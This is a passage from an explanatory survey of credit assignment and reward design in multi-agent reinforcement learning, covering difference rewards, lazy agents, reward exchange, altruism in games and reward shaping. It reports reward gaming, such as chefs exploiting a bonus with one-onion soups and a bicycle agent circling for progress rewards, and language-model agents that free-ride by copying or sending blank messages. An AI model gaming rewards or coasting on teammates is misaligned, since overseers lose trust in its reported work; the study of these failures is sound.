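To calculate a difference reward, the designer has to know what the group would have scored if the agent had acted differently. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, note that this takes either the complete reward function or a resettable simulator, and that it can be hard to choose a suitable default action to compare with the agent's own. They avoid needing a default by comparing the reward for the agent's action with the average reward over the actions its policy might have chosen. When the reward function is unavailable, they train a neural network to estimate it. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead selects the default from the agent's own experience, so the method also works for continuous actions such as steering.

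Delayed effects are harder to handle. Wolpert and Tumer's full definition removes everything the agent's action later influences, which they could only estimate in practice. Simpler versions make the comparison one step at a time. Suppose the first warehouse robot hands over a crate at step 1 and its partner loads it at step 5. If the first robot had stood still at step 5, the partner would still have loaded the crate, so a step-by-step difference reward gives the first robot no reward for the delivery. Castellini and colleagues prove that difference rewards reduce noise without changing the average learning update. But they assume that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action, which may not be true once that action has changed later states.

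If both robots are needed, removing either one means that no crate reaches the truck. The full difference reward then gives each robot all 6 points, as a team reward would, so its signal is no clearer.

Aligned agents can still settle on a poor equilibrium. In the stag hunt, with hunting hares as the default action, a hunter's difference reward for hunting the stag is 15 if the other hunter joins in and −9 if not. Hunting the stag is then the better choice if the other hunter does so with probability above 3/8, compared with 11/12 under the original rewards. This makes learning more likely to reach the good equilibrium, but hunting hares is still an equilibrium. If the weights in G are wrong, difference rewards align every agent with the wrong total.

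### Lazy agents

Team rewards can also lead some agents to stop contributing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns a useful policy, and a second is discouraged from learning because its exploration hinders the first and lowers the team reward. The paper gives the example of two footballers rewarded for their team's goals. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker one with 10%. Each shot the weaker player takes instead of its teammate lowers the team's expected total by 0.2 goals, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

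Sunehag and colleagues proposed a learner that splits the team's value into a sum of one term per agent. It did much better overall than agents that each learned directly from the team reward. But in a task where two agents fetched objects through a single corridor, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same neural network.

A difference reward wouldn't help the weaker footballer, whose shots lower the expected number of goals. But it removes the incentive to free-ride (collect a reward for teammates' work), because an agent that makes no difference earns 0.

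Lazy agents have also appeared in teams of language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair in which one agent planned and the other reasoned, with a single reward for the final answer. During training, the reasoning agent came to contribute little, often copying or summarising the planner's messages or sending blank ones. The pair's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after. Instructions against trivial replies raised it to 75.6.

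The shared reward was only part of the cause. The training algorithm divided each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns, so each turn of a two-turn conversation counted twice as much as a turn of an equally successful four-turn one. Lazy conversations tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. Removing this division helped but didn't eliminate the problem, so Zhang and colleagues also rewarded messages according to their influence, which they measured by hiding a message and checking how much the probability of the next one changed.

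Evidence on whether language-model teams need individual credit is mixed. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a "thinker" that passes its reasoning to a "solver". They based the thinker's reward on the pair's result minus the result the solver got alone. Four models scored between 1 and 2.2 percentage points higher on the main mathematics test with this reward than with a shared one. On a smaller test, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. The method also required extra calls to the program that checks answers, so the two methods didn't use equal amounts of computing.

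In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) avoid extra reward calls by using data from ordinary training to fit a simple model of each agent's contribution. On a programming task with agents acting in a fixed order, their method lost 61% less reward during training than shared credit did.

On the other hand, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents with no individual credit. Their average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. All nine agents used the same network, which may have helped prevent laziness, as it did for Sunehag and colleagues. Zarov and colleagues didn't test whether individual credit would have done better, so their result shows only that a shared reward can be enough. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026)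 still lists free-riding under shared rewards as an open problem.

### A kitchen divided by a counter

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) tests credit allocation directly in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen often used to study cooperation. Two chefs put onions into a pot, cook them and deliver the soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter divides the kitchen. One chef, the supplier, can reach the onions and dishes, and the other, the cook, can reach the pots and the serving area. An episode lasts 400 steps. Each three-onion soup earns a reward of 20, which Urgun and Gungor split equally between the chefs, and any other soup earns nothing.

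*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) explains why this layout is hard to learn. The supplier gets no reward until the cook knows how to use the items it receives, but the cook can't learn to use them until the supplier hands some over, which rarely happens by chance. When Urgun and Gungor rewarded only deliveries, the chefs scored 0.

The simulator therefore has built-in bonuses of 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for fetching a dish when one is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, still uses these values. In Urgun and Gungor's experiments, the built-in scheme gave each bonus to the chef that performed the action.

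This scheme had two faults. First, chefs could start cooking before a recipe was complete, and the bonus of 5 applied to any cooked soup. In 150 evaluation episodes, the trained chefs delivered 407 soups, all invalid, and 386 contained a single onion. This is unsurprising, because a one-onion soup earns the cook 3 + 5 = 8. A proper soup earns it 9 + 5 + 10 = 24, where the 10 is its half of the delivery reward. That is also 8 per onion, but the cook has to wait for three onions to get it.

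Second, the cook earned 3 for each onion it put in the pot, while the supplier earned nothing for handing the onion over.

### Changing only the recipient

Urgun and Gungor's hand-designed reward kept the same bonuses but split each one equally between the chefs, which was enough to get them cooperating. The average return rose from 0.4 to 65.6, or from one proper soup in 50 episodes to about 3.3 per episode. The 95% interval for the difference was 40.9 to 91.6. The chefs still received 5 between them for collecting a worthless soup, and they still delivered 1.2 invalid soups per episode.

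Urgun and Gungor ran a second test on the best reward their repair method had found. For each useful onion placed in the pot, this reward gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. When they gave all 6 to the cook instead, the return fell from about 68 to 0.4, and it fell in all five training runs. Useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. They replayed all 120,000 steps of the final evaluations and confirmed that both rules gave the team the same total bonus. The supplier's small share had been enough to keep it handing over onions.

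### The diagnostic and the repair loop

Urgun and Gungor also built a diagnostic to find faults like the bonus for worthless soups. It takes a recorded moment from the game and runs the next step twice in the simulator. In one version, a chef performs the action in question while its partner stays put, and in the other both stay put. The gap is

gap = (the chef's reward for acting) − (the chef's reward for staying put)

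A reward's gap should be positive for starting or collecting a valid soup and negative for starting or collecting an invalid one. With the built-in bonuses, the gap was +5 for collecting an invalid soup and 0 for starting one. The test covers only one step, so it can reveal a bad local incentive but can't predict what the chefs will learn.

A large language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used these measurements to rewrite the reward, which was a short program. It examined the gaps and records of earlier training, identified a mismatch, and changed the terms responsible. It could test a change in training runs a quarter of the normal length before a full run. The search had two rounds of two candidates each, and the one with the highest task return, measured without bonuses, became the starting point for the next round. The best program was then used in another training run with a second random seed,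 and it replaced the original only if its average return over the two runs was higher.

The search in Forced Coordination went as follows:

| Reward | Gap for starting an invalid soup | Gap for collecting one | Return in one development run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0 | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalise both invalid events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Also share credit for placing onions | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
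| Make the gap for collecting negative | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Also credit the supplier for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Penalising invalid soups stopped the chefs from making them but gave the chefs no reason to learn to make proper ones. The return rose to 110.7 only when the language model added shared credit for onions and a small penalty for picking up a dish too early. That reward still had a slightly positive gap for collecting invalid soups, so cooperation didn't require correcting every gap.

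In Overcooked, the diagnostic checked only which soups the reward favoured. It didn't measure the most important fault, which was that the supplier needed a share of the reward, so the language model had to infer this.

Urgun and Gungor measured shared incentives in a second game, Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must collect each piece of food together. Their diagnostic measures the distance from each piece to the farther agent, and the piece with the smallest such distance is the common target. If one piece is 2 and 9 steps away from the two agents and another is 5 steps from both, the second is the target. The hand-designed reward gave an agent 0.056 on average for approaching its own nearest food, even when this took the team away from the common target. With the repaired reward, this average fell to −0.010, and the amount given for progress towards the common target rose from 0.031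 to 0.086.

### Results on three tasks

Urgun and Gungor compared five ways of obtaining a reward. Besides the delivery reward alone and the hand-designed bonuses, they tested three uses of the same language model, each with a search budget equal to six full training runs. One followed Eureka, an earlier method in which a model rewrites a reward after seeing training statistics. The other two let the model inspect records and run its own tests, either with or without the diagnostic. The third task, Asymmetric Advantages, was another Overcooked layout, where each chef has its own ingredients and serving counter but both share two pots. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five new training runs:

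| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.704 ± 0.316 |
| Hand-designed | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.664 ± 0.215 |
| Eureka method | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.742 ± 0.330 |
| Model without diagnostic | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.747 ± 0.212 |
| Model with diagnostic | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.882 ± 0.069 |

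The model with the diagnostic came first on every task, but the evidence that the diagnostic caused this is weak. In Forced Coordination, the 95% interval for its lead over the hand-designed reward was −8.8 to 50.3, which includes zero. Its lead over the model without the diagnostic was larger, with an interval of 5.9 to 93.9. After twice as much training, all of these intervals included zero, and the Eureka method was only 4.9 points behind (163.1 against 168.0). In Asymmetric Advantages, the diagnostic added about 8 points, far less than the variation between runs.

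The choice of random seeds mattered almost as much as the choice of reward. The repaired reward scored 128.7 in the run that led to its selection, 87.2 on the five seeds in the table, and about 68 on the five seeds of the allocation test. Some of the drop from 128.7 to 87.2 is expected when a search keeps the best of several noisy results. The 19-point gap between the two five-seed scores is nearly as large as the repaired reward's 21.6-point lead over the hand-designed one.

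Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, with one language model and teams of two, and they designed the diagnostics by hand for each task. These limits matter less for their finding about allocation, where both tests showed a drop of more than 65 points and both intervals were far from zero. But the task was an extreme case, because only the supplier could fetch onions. If both chefs could have fetched them, the cook could have earned its bonus alone, and rewarding only the acting chef would probably have done less harm.

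### When allocation makes no difference

The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. Urgun and Gungor's learner kept a separate reward and estimate of future return for each chef. Many cooperative learners, including Sunehag and colleagues' method, train on a single team reward. If a designer adds the chefs' rewards together before training, the learner receives 6 whether the split was 4.5 + 1.5 or 6 + 0. Setting team spirit to 1 in OpenAI Five also removes the difference between splits, because every hero then receives the team's average reward.

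With such a learner, a designer can't fix a lazy supplier by moving part of the bonus from the cook to the supplier. Either the learning algorithm has to work out each agent's contribution, or the designer has to keep the rewards separate.

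## How much should each agent's reward depend on the others' rewards?

Difference rewards can be hard to calculate. A simpler way to reduce conflicts of interest is to give each agent a fixed share of the others' rewards. This adds only one weight, but the designer can still get it wrong.

### Reward exchange

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, call this arrangement reward exchange. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If ρ_i is agent i's reward before the exchange, the agent trains on

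r_i = s·ρ_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

At s = 1, each agent receives only its own reward, and at s = 1/n, all agents receive the same team reward. OpenAI Five's "team spirit" is the same scheme with a different parameter.

A public-goods game shows how much sharing is enough. Suppose that four agents have 1 point each, which they can keep or put into a common fund. The fund doubles in value, and each agent gets a quarter of it. An agent that contributes its point gets back 0.5, so it loses 0.5 overall, and each of the other three gains 0.5. Selfish agents therefore contribute nothing and end up with 4 points in total, when they could have had 8. Under reward exchange, contributing changes an agent's reward by

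−0.5·s + (1 − s)/3 × 1.5 = 0.5 − s

The agent gains by contributing if it keeps less than half of its own reward. Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level, s*, as the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. In this game s* is 0.5, or strictly just below it, because an agent that keeps exactly half is indifferent. By the same reasoning, the two hurrying robots would both yield if each kept less than two-thirds of its own reward.

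The threshold is sharp, since at s = 0.51 nobody contributes and the total is 4, while at s = 0.49 everyone contributes and the total is 8. It also depends on group size. If the fund multiplies contributions by k, contributing changes an agent's reward by k/n − s, so s* = k/n. With doubled contributions, s* is 0.5 for four agents and 0.1 for 20, so a share between those values produces full cooperation in the smaller group and none in the larger one.

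Sharing too much can also do harm. Suppose the fund shrinks contributions to 0.8 of their value, so each point contributed lowers the group's total by 0.2. Contributing a point now changes an agent's reward by 0.2 − s, so an agent that keeps only a tenth of its reward (s = 0.1) will still contribute. It gives each other agent's reward three times the weight of its own. A team reward avoids this mistake because an agent then gains exactly when the total rises.

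Cooperation can also increase in stages. If the fund triples the first half-point of each contribution and doubles the rest, agents contribute half a point when s is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the whole point only when s is below 0.5. A designer who sees some cooperation at s = 0.6 might wrongly conclude that the agents are already sharing enough.

The self-interest level comes from earlier work on one-shot games by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), who also let each agent give different shares of its reward to different recipients. They found that similar-looking dilemmas can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which agents affect which others. In some games, the right pattern of transfers keeps the required sharing from growing with the number of agents, while in others large groups have to share almost all of their rewards.

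### Estimating the threshold by training

We can calculate s* with simple arithmetic in the public-goods game, but not in most Markov games, where nobody can list all the policies and compare their returns. Willis and colleagues therefore estimated s* by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick. Apples grow back faster when more of them are left in the same patch, and a patch with none left never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents earn the same reward per apple, but apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward the eater and mushrooms that reward the group.

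In the first stage of the training curriculum, Willis and colleagues added players one at a time, without any reward sharing. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven picked every apple and had none left. An agent that picks an apple gets all of the benefit, but the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

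Willis and colleagues then lowered s in steps and continued training the same agents, with 9,000 episodes at each step. They started from selfish agents on purpose, so that a given s would count as sufficient only if it could pull agents out of bad habits. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. Their estimate of s* was the largest s whose total reward was not significantly below the best average, according to Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference. The threshold for significance was 0.1. The table gives the average total reward near the estimate, with standard deviations in brackets:

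| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 (504) |

Estimates of s* range from 0.29 to 0.33 in Commons Harvest and from 0.25 to 0.29 in Clean Up. A team reward corresponds to 0.14, so the agents could keep about twice as much of their own reward as under a team reward.

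In Commons Harvest, lowering s from 0.33 to 0.29 raised the total by 83%. It also cut the spread between seeds to about a quarter, which suggests that at 0.33 some groups had learned restraint and others had not. A designer who ran only one seed at 0.33 could have seen either result. In Clean Up, the total rose more gradually, by 27% over two steps.

The estimate for Clean Up depends on the significance threshold. At s = 0.29 the p-value was 0.06, so with the more common threshold of 0.05, s* would have been between 0.29 and 0.33, as in Commons Harvest. Agents at lower values of s had also trained for longer, because each step continued from the one before, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

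A second experiment partly answers this objection. Willis and colleagues took policies that had only ever played alone and trained them in full groups at a fixed s. Without sharing, the agents never learned to cooperate. They did best at s*, slightly better than with a team reward, which fits the earlier evidence that team rewards give a noisier signal. They also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, at a value slightly above the estimated range. The threshold therefore depends on where training starts, because agents that have already learned to be selfish need more sharing.

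Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma, because eating green mushrooms is in each agent's own interest. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, divided among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later benefits when the others eat the new growth. Agents that trained without the curriculum never learned this and ate almost only red ones. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total, because the problem was this failure to learn what was in their own interest.

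### Why more altruism can make the worst case worse

These experiments suggest that more sharing is safe, up to the point where the learning signal becomes too noisy. A body of theory on altruism in games reaches a less comfortable conclusion. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study agents that each try to minimise

(own cost) + α × (everyone else's costs)

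The altruism level α runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that counts all costs equally. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so an altruism level of α is equivalent to reward exchange with a share of s = 1/(1 + (n − 1)·α). With seven agents, s = 0.29 corresponds to α = 0.4.

They ask how the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, changes with α in four types of game. In a linear congestion game, each agent picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource rises in proportion to its number of users, possibly on top of a fixed delay. A symmetric singleton game is the special case in which every agent picks one resource from the same list, like jobs choosing between machines. In a cost-sharing game, each resource has a fixed cost that its users split equally. In a valid-utility game, agents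 choose resources that add value to the group with diminishing returns, and each agent earns at least what it contributes. The worst cases are:

| Type of game | Price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, n agents | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | no limit |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric singleton congestion | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

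Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had already proved the two congestion results for equilibria in which agents don't randomise. Chen and colleagues extended the first result to randomised equilibria. They showed that the second doesn't extend, because if agents in singleton games may randomise, the price of anarchy is at least 2 at every level of altruism.

A small version of their cost-sharing example shows how altruism can backfire. Suppose four warehouse robots share a charging station that costs 7 to run, so each pays 1.75. Another station costs 1 to run. A selfish robot would switch and pay 1, and the others would follow. But the first robot to leave raises the other three robots' costs to 2.33 each, a total increase of 1.75. A robot with α = 0.5 counts half of that increase, 0.875, against the 0.75 it would save by leaving, so it stays. The other robots stay for the same reason, and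 the group pays 7 when it could pay 1.

The congestion games have similar traps. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, three fully altruistic drivers each have a delay of 9, although 3 each is possible. Any driver could cut its own delay to 8 by changing route. A selfish driver would do so, but a fully altruistic one has no reason to, because the change would add 1 to the others' delays.

A selfish agent leaves any arrangement if it would gain by doing so. An altruistic agent also counts the effects on everyone else, so it may stay in arrangements that a selfish agent would leave, some bad and some good. Chen and colleagues also studied the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. As α rises from 0 to 1, their upper limit on it falls from 2 to 1 in linear congestion games and from 2.08 to 1 in cost sharing among four agents. More altruism can therefore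 improve the best equilibrium while making the worst one worse.

### Reconciling the theory with the experiments

The two sets of results are compatible. The theory covers every game of a given type and every equilibrium, including ones that learning agents might never reach, whereas Willis and colleagues measured where five training runs ended up in each of three games.

Sharing also worked in Commons Harvest and Clean Up because both are social dilemmas. Under the definition that Willis and colleagues use, this means that the total reward rises whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. With a team reward, every agent then gains by switching, so mutual defection can't be an equilibrium. The charging stations don't meet this condition, because the first robot to switch raises the group's cost from 7 to 8, and the cost falls below 7 only when all four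 have switched. Sharing rewards therefore removes conflicts of interest, but it doesn't help agents make a change that benefits them only if they make it together.

Commons Harvest shows some sign of this second problem. One agent playing alone collected more apples than any group of seven. With a team reward, all seven agents would have received more reward if six had stood idle in a corner while one picked apples, but they never learned to do this. Willis and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners.

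A designer can check the condition before relying on reward exchange. Willis and colleagues checked it by mixing cooperative and selfish policies in different numbers and measuring the total reward for each mixture. In Commons Harvest, the total rose with each additional cooperator. In Externality Mushrooms, it was highest with one defector.

The effect of altruism also depends on how individual rewards are defined. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) shows that altruism leaves the worst case unchanged if each agent's own cost already equals the cost it adds to the group, which is the idea behind a difference reward. The agent can't influence the rest of the group's cost, so giving that remainder any weight, even a negative one, changes none of its decisions. A designer who already uses difference rewards therefore gains nothing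 by adding a weight on the group's total.

### Unequal and excessive sharing

Reward exchange treats all agents alike, but designers may want agents to care more about some partners than others, such as those nearby. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) allows a separate weight for every pair of agents. As long as no agent weighs another above itself, the price of anarchy in linear congestion games is at most 17/3 (about 5.7), compared with 3 for equal weights. If some agent does weigh another above itself, the price of anarchy has no upper bound.

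Unequal weights can also leave a game without a pure equilibrium, in which no agent randomises. Bilò proves that such an equilibrium always exists if no agent weighs another's reward above its own and each pair of agents weigh each other's rewards equally. He also gives three-player games with no such equilibrium in which only one of these conditions fails.

Too much altruism hurts even in symmetric singleton games, where some altruism is most useful. Bilò reports a formula by Caragiannis and colleagues in which the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 1 as an agent's weight on others rises to equal its weight on itself. It then rises to 1.25 when the agent weights others twice as much as itself, and grows without limit as the agent's weight on itself approaches zero.

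Sharing rewards can also do harm when a designer controls only some of the agents. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, considers road traffic in which each driver is a negligible part of the flow. Some drivers are fully altruistic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest are selfish. In the networks he studies, the altruists can make congestion worse than if all drivers were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic, and disappears as the fraction approaches 0 or 1. When all drivers are equally altruistic, however, worst-case congestion falls as altruism rises, according to earlier work cited by Bilò. A fleet tuned in a simulator where every car shares rewards could therefore behave worse on roads with human drivers. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel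 Nonatomic Congestion Games*, later looked for conditions under which altruists are guaranteed to help.

All of these results concern one-shot games and describe equilibria. They do not establish that learning agents would reach the bad ones.

### Own junction against neighbours

Traffic signals offer a direct test of the weight on others, because each junction's choices affect the queues at the next. In a master's thesis at the University of California, Davis, Guo (2019) trained a separate controller for each of 16 junctions in a simulated 4 × 4 grid of one-way streets. Each controller's reward was based on changes in waiting time, and combined its own junction with its immediate neighbours:

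reward = (w × own result + sum of neighbours' results) / (w + number of neighbours)

Guo tried nine values of w from 0 to 1,000. Median delay, queue length and fuel use were lowest at 2. Results were worst at 0, where a controller's reward contains nothing about its own junction. At 1,000, where neighbours hardly count, results were uncompetitive but not nearly as bad as at 0. This fits the theory on excessive altruism, and suggests that it is safer to give neighbours too little weight than to ignore an agent's own results.

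For the same w, a controller's own junction makes up a larger share of its reward when it has fewer neighbours. With w = 2, that share is half at a corner of the grid, where a controller has two neighbours, and a third in the middle, where it has four. A designer who wanted the share to be the same at every junction would have to vary w with the number of neighbours.

The benefit of sharing rewards was also small. Guo compared three versions of the controllers with a standard method that gives the green light to the longest queue:

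| Controllers | Average delay per vehicle (seconds) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Longest queue first | 181.5 | |
| Independent learners | 158.3 | 12.8% |
| Learners that share observations | 120.3 | 33.7% |
| Learners that share observations and rewards (w = 2) | 118.8 | 34.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement over independent learners came from letting controllers see their neighbours' traffic. Sharing rewards cut the average delay by a further 1.5 seconds. Guo chose w = 2 based on its results on the same test traffic pattern he used for this comparison, which gives the last row a slight advantage. The sweep is stronger evidence that w = 0 is bad than that 2 is better than 1 or 3.

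The average doesn't show how results differed between junctions. Compared with sharing observations alone, sharing rewards raised the average delay at 9 of the 16 junctions and lowered it at 7. At one junction the delay rose from 66.8 to 73.8 seconds, and at another it fell from 98.7 to 87.9 seconds.

### The total is also a proxy

Whether those nine junctions matter depends on what the designer wants. Willis and colleagues measure success by the sum of all rewards, as most of this work does, and Chen and colleagues measure failure by a total cost. A sum gives an even division the same score as a division of the same total in which one agent gets everything, so it is itself an incomplete proxy if the designer cares how the results are divided.

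In Clean Up, for example, one agent in a recorded run after training with reward exchange had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples. If the other six shared the best average total of 4,613 apples equally, at 769 each, and s were 0.25, the exchange would make the rewards fairly even, raising the cleaner's from 0 to 577 and lowering each other agent's from 769 to 673.

If the agents are robots with one owner, this doesn't matter, because the rewards are only training signals and the owner wants the apples. It matters if the agents represent people and the exchange exists only during training. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could share part of their profits to discourage overfishing. These would be real payments, and without them the country that did the conservation work would bear the whole cost.

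*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) found that the settings with the highest total return often left one agent with almost nothing. The paper therefore also reports the lowest individual return and Nash welfare, which is based on multiplying the agents' returns instead of adding them. Returns of 9 and 1 have a higher sum than returns of 4 and 4, but a lower product (9 against 16). In the paper's version of Commons Harvest, agents that could see each other's true rewards produced the highest total return, but almost all of the extra return went to one agent, so Nash welfare did not improve.

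### Inequity aversion

Designers can also put a weight on inequality directly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike being worse off than others and, separately, dislike being better off. Each agent trains on

r_i = ρ_i − a × (average amount by which others are ahead of it) − b × (average amount by which it is ahead of others)

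The comparison uses a running total of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less. Suppose one agent cleans the river and has a total of 0, while two others pick apples and have totals of 10 each. The cleaner loses 10a, and each picker loses 5b, since it is 10 ahead of one agent and level with the other.

Hughes and colleagues found that aversion to being ahead works best in public-goods games such as Clean Up, because it gives an agent that has picked more than the others an immediate reason to clean. In groups of five agents with this aversion, two learned to clean consistently. When the researchers delayed the penalty for being ahead, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the timing of the signal matters as well as its size. The approach also works only if enough agents have the aversion.

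Aversion to being behind works best in games that require restraint, such as Harvest, and even a few agents with this aversion can be enough. They fire a beam at agents that take too much, which makes doing so immediately unprofitable. The same aversion could also lead them to attack agents that are ahead for legitimate reasons, so the designer has to know why agents earn different amounts.

An altruism weight and a fairness weight can also be combined. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a formula that, for two agents, is

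(w·own^p + (1 − w)·other^p)^(1/p)

Here w is the weight on the agent's own return, and a lower p means a stronger preference for equality. With w = 0.5, returns of 9 and 1 have a value of 5 if p is 1, and 4 if p is 0.5. As p becomes very negative, their value approaches 1, the lower of the two returns. Returns of 5 and 5 have a value of 5 for any p. In Clean Up and Harvest, agents with this objective earned a higher total return and divided it more equally than agents with inequity aversion alone.

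### Social value orientation

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, is an angle that represents how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. At 0° only the person's own outcome counts, and at 45° the two count equally. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents these orientations. Their results suggest that agents trained in groups with varied orientations learn more general and better-performing policies than agents trained in uniform groups. If so, it may be a mistake to look for one best weight for all agents.

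The angle can enter the reward in two ways. The first uses it to set fixed weights on the agent's own reward and the others' average reward, much as reward exchange does. The second treats it as a target and penalizes the agent for any difference between the target and its actual angle, which is the arctangent of the others' average running total of reward divided by its own. With a target of 45°, the penalty is zero whether every agent has a total of 5 or every agent has 50. An agent can also reduce the penalty by lowering the others' rewards, which the first version never encourages.

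This becomes a problem when agents are not alike. In *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), five agents in Harvest earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. If one agent of each kind picks 10 apples, they earn 5 and 15 for identical behaviour. For the low-reward agent, the angle is about 72°, well away from a 45° target. Demir and colleagues found that low-reward agents with this target aimed their beams at the high-reward agents in particular, since this narrowed the gap. Inequity aversion penalized the low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the others collected the apples.

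To correct this, Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's running total so that 0 is the lowest value that agent has had and 1 is the highest. They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner always serves five extra years. If both cooperate, the sentences are 1 year and 6 years, which looks unfair, but each is two-thirds of the way from that prisoner's worst outcome to the best. They also gave agents separate weights on the social term, so that agents with more influence on the environment could have a stronger incentive to cooperate. With these changes, both kinds of agents in Harvest cooperated, and the targeted attacks stopped. The designer still has to choose the separate weights by hand.

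### When agents can't see each other's rewards

All of these schemes require knowing what the other agents earn. A designer who trains every agent in one simulator has this information, but car manufacturers, for example, would have no reason to share their cars' rewards with one another. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw others do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

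The best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards, both in Clean Up and in Escape Room, a game where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. With inequity aversion in Clean Up, they produced more in total and left the worst-off agent with more than twice as much. But if agents value different things, the estimate reflects the observer's values instead of those of the agent the observer is trying to help, so the estimate is another proxy.

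Mohamed and colleagues also gave each agent a record of every agent's estimated returns from earlier episodes, and gave less weight to the gains of agents that had been ahead. In Escape Room, the agents then took turns pulling the lever, whereas before, the same agents had always taken the penalty for pulling it.

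## Can helper rewards be added without changing what the agents settle on?

Designers share rewards between agents to change what the agents settle on, but they add shaping rewards only to speed up learning. Shaping rewards often change the final behaviour anyway. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress towards a goal on a bicycle. The agent learned to ride in circles, which earned the progress reward repeatedly, and never went to the goal.

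### Rewarding position instead of events

Suppose an agent can move between two places, A and B, and the designer gives it +1 for each move from A to B. The move back carries no penalty, so the agent can collect the bonus every second step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first bonus counts for 1, the next for 0.81, and so on, for a total of about 5.3. If a goal elsewhere is worth 4, going back and forth is the better policy.

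In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

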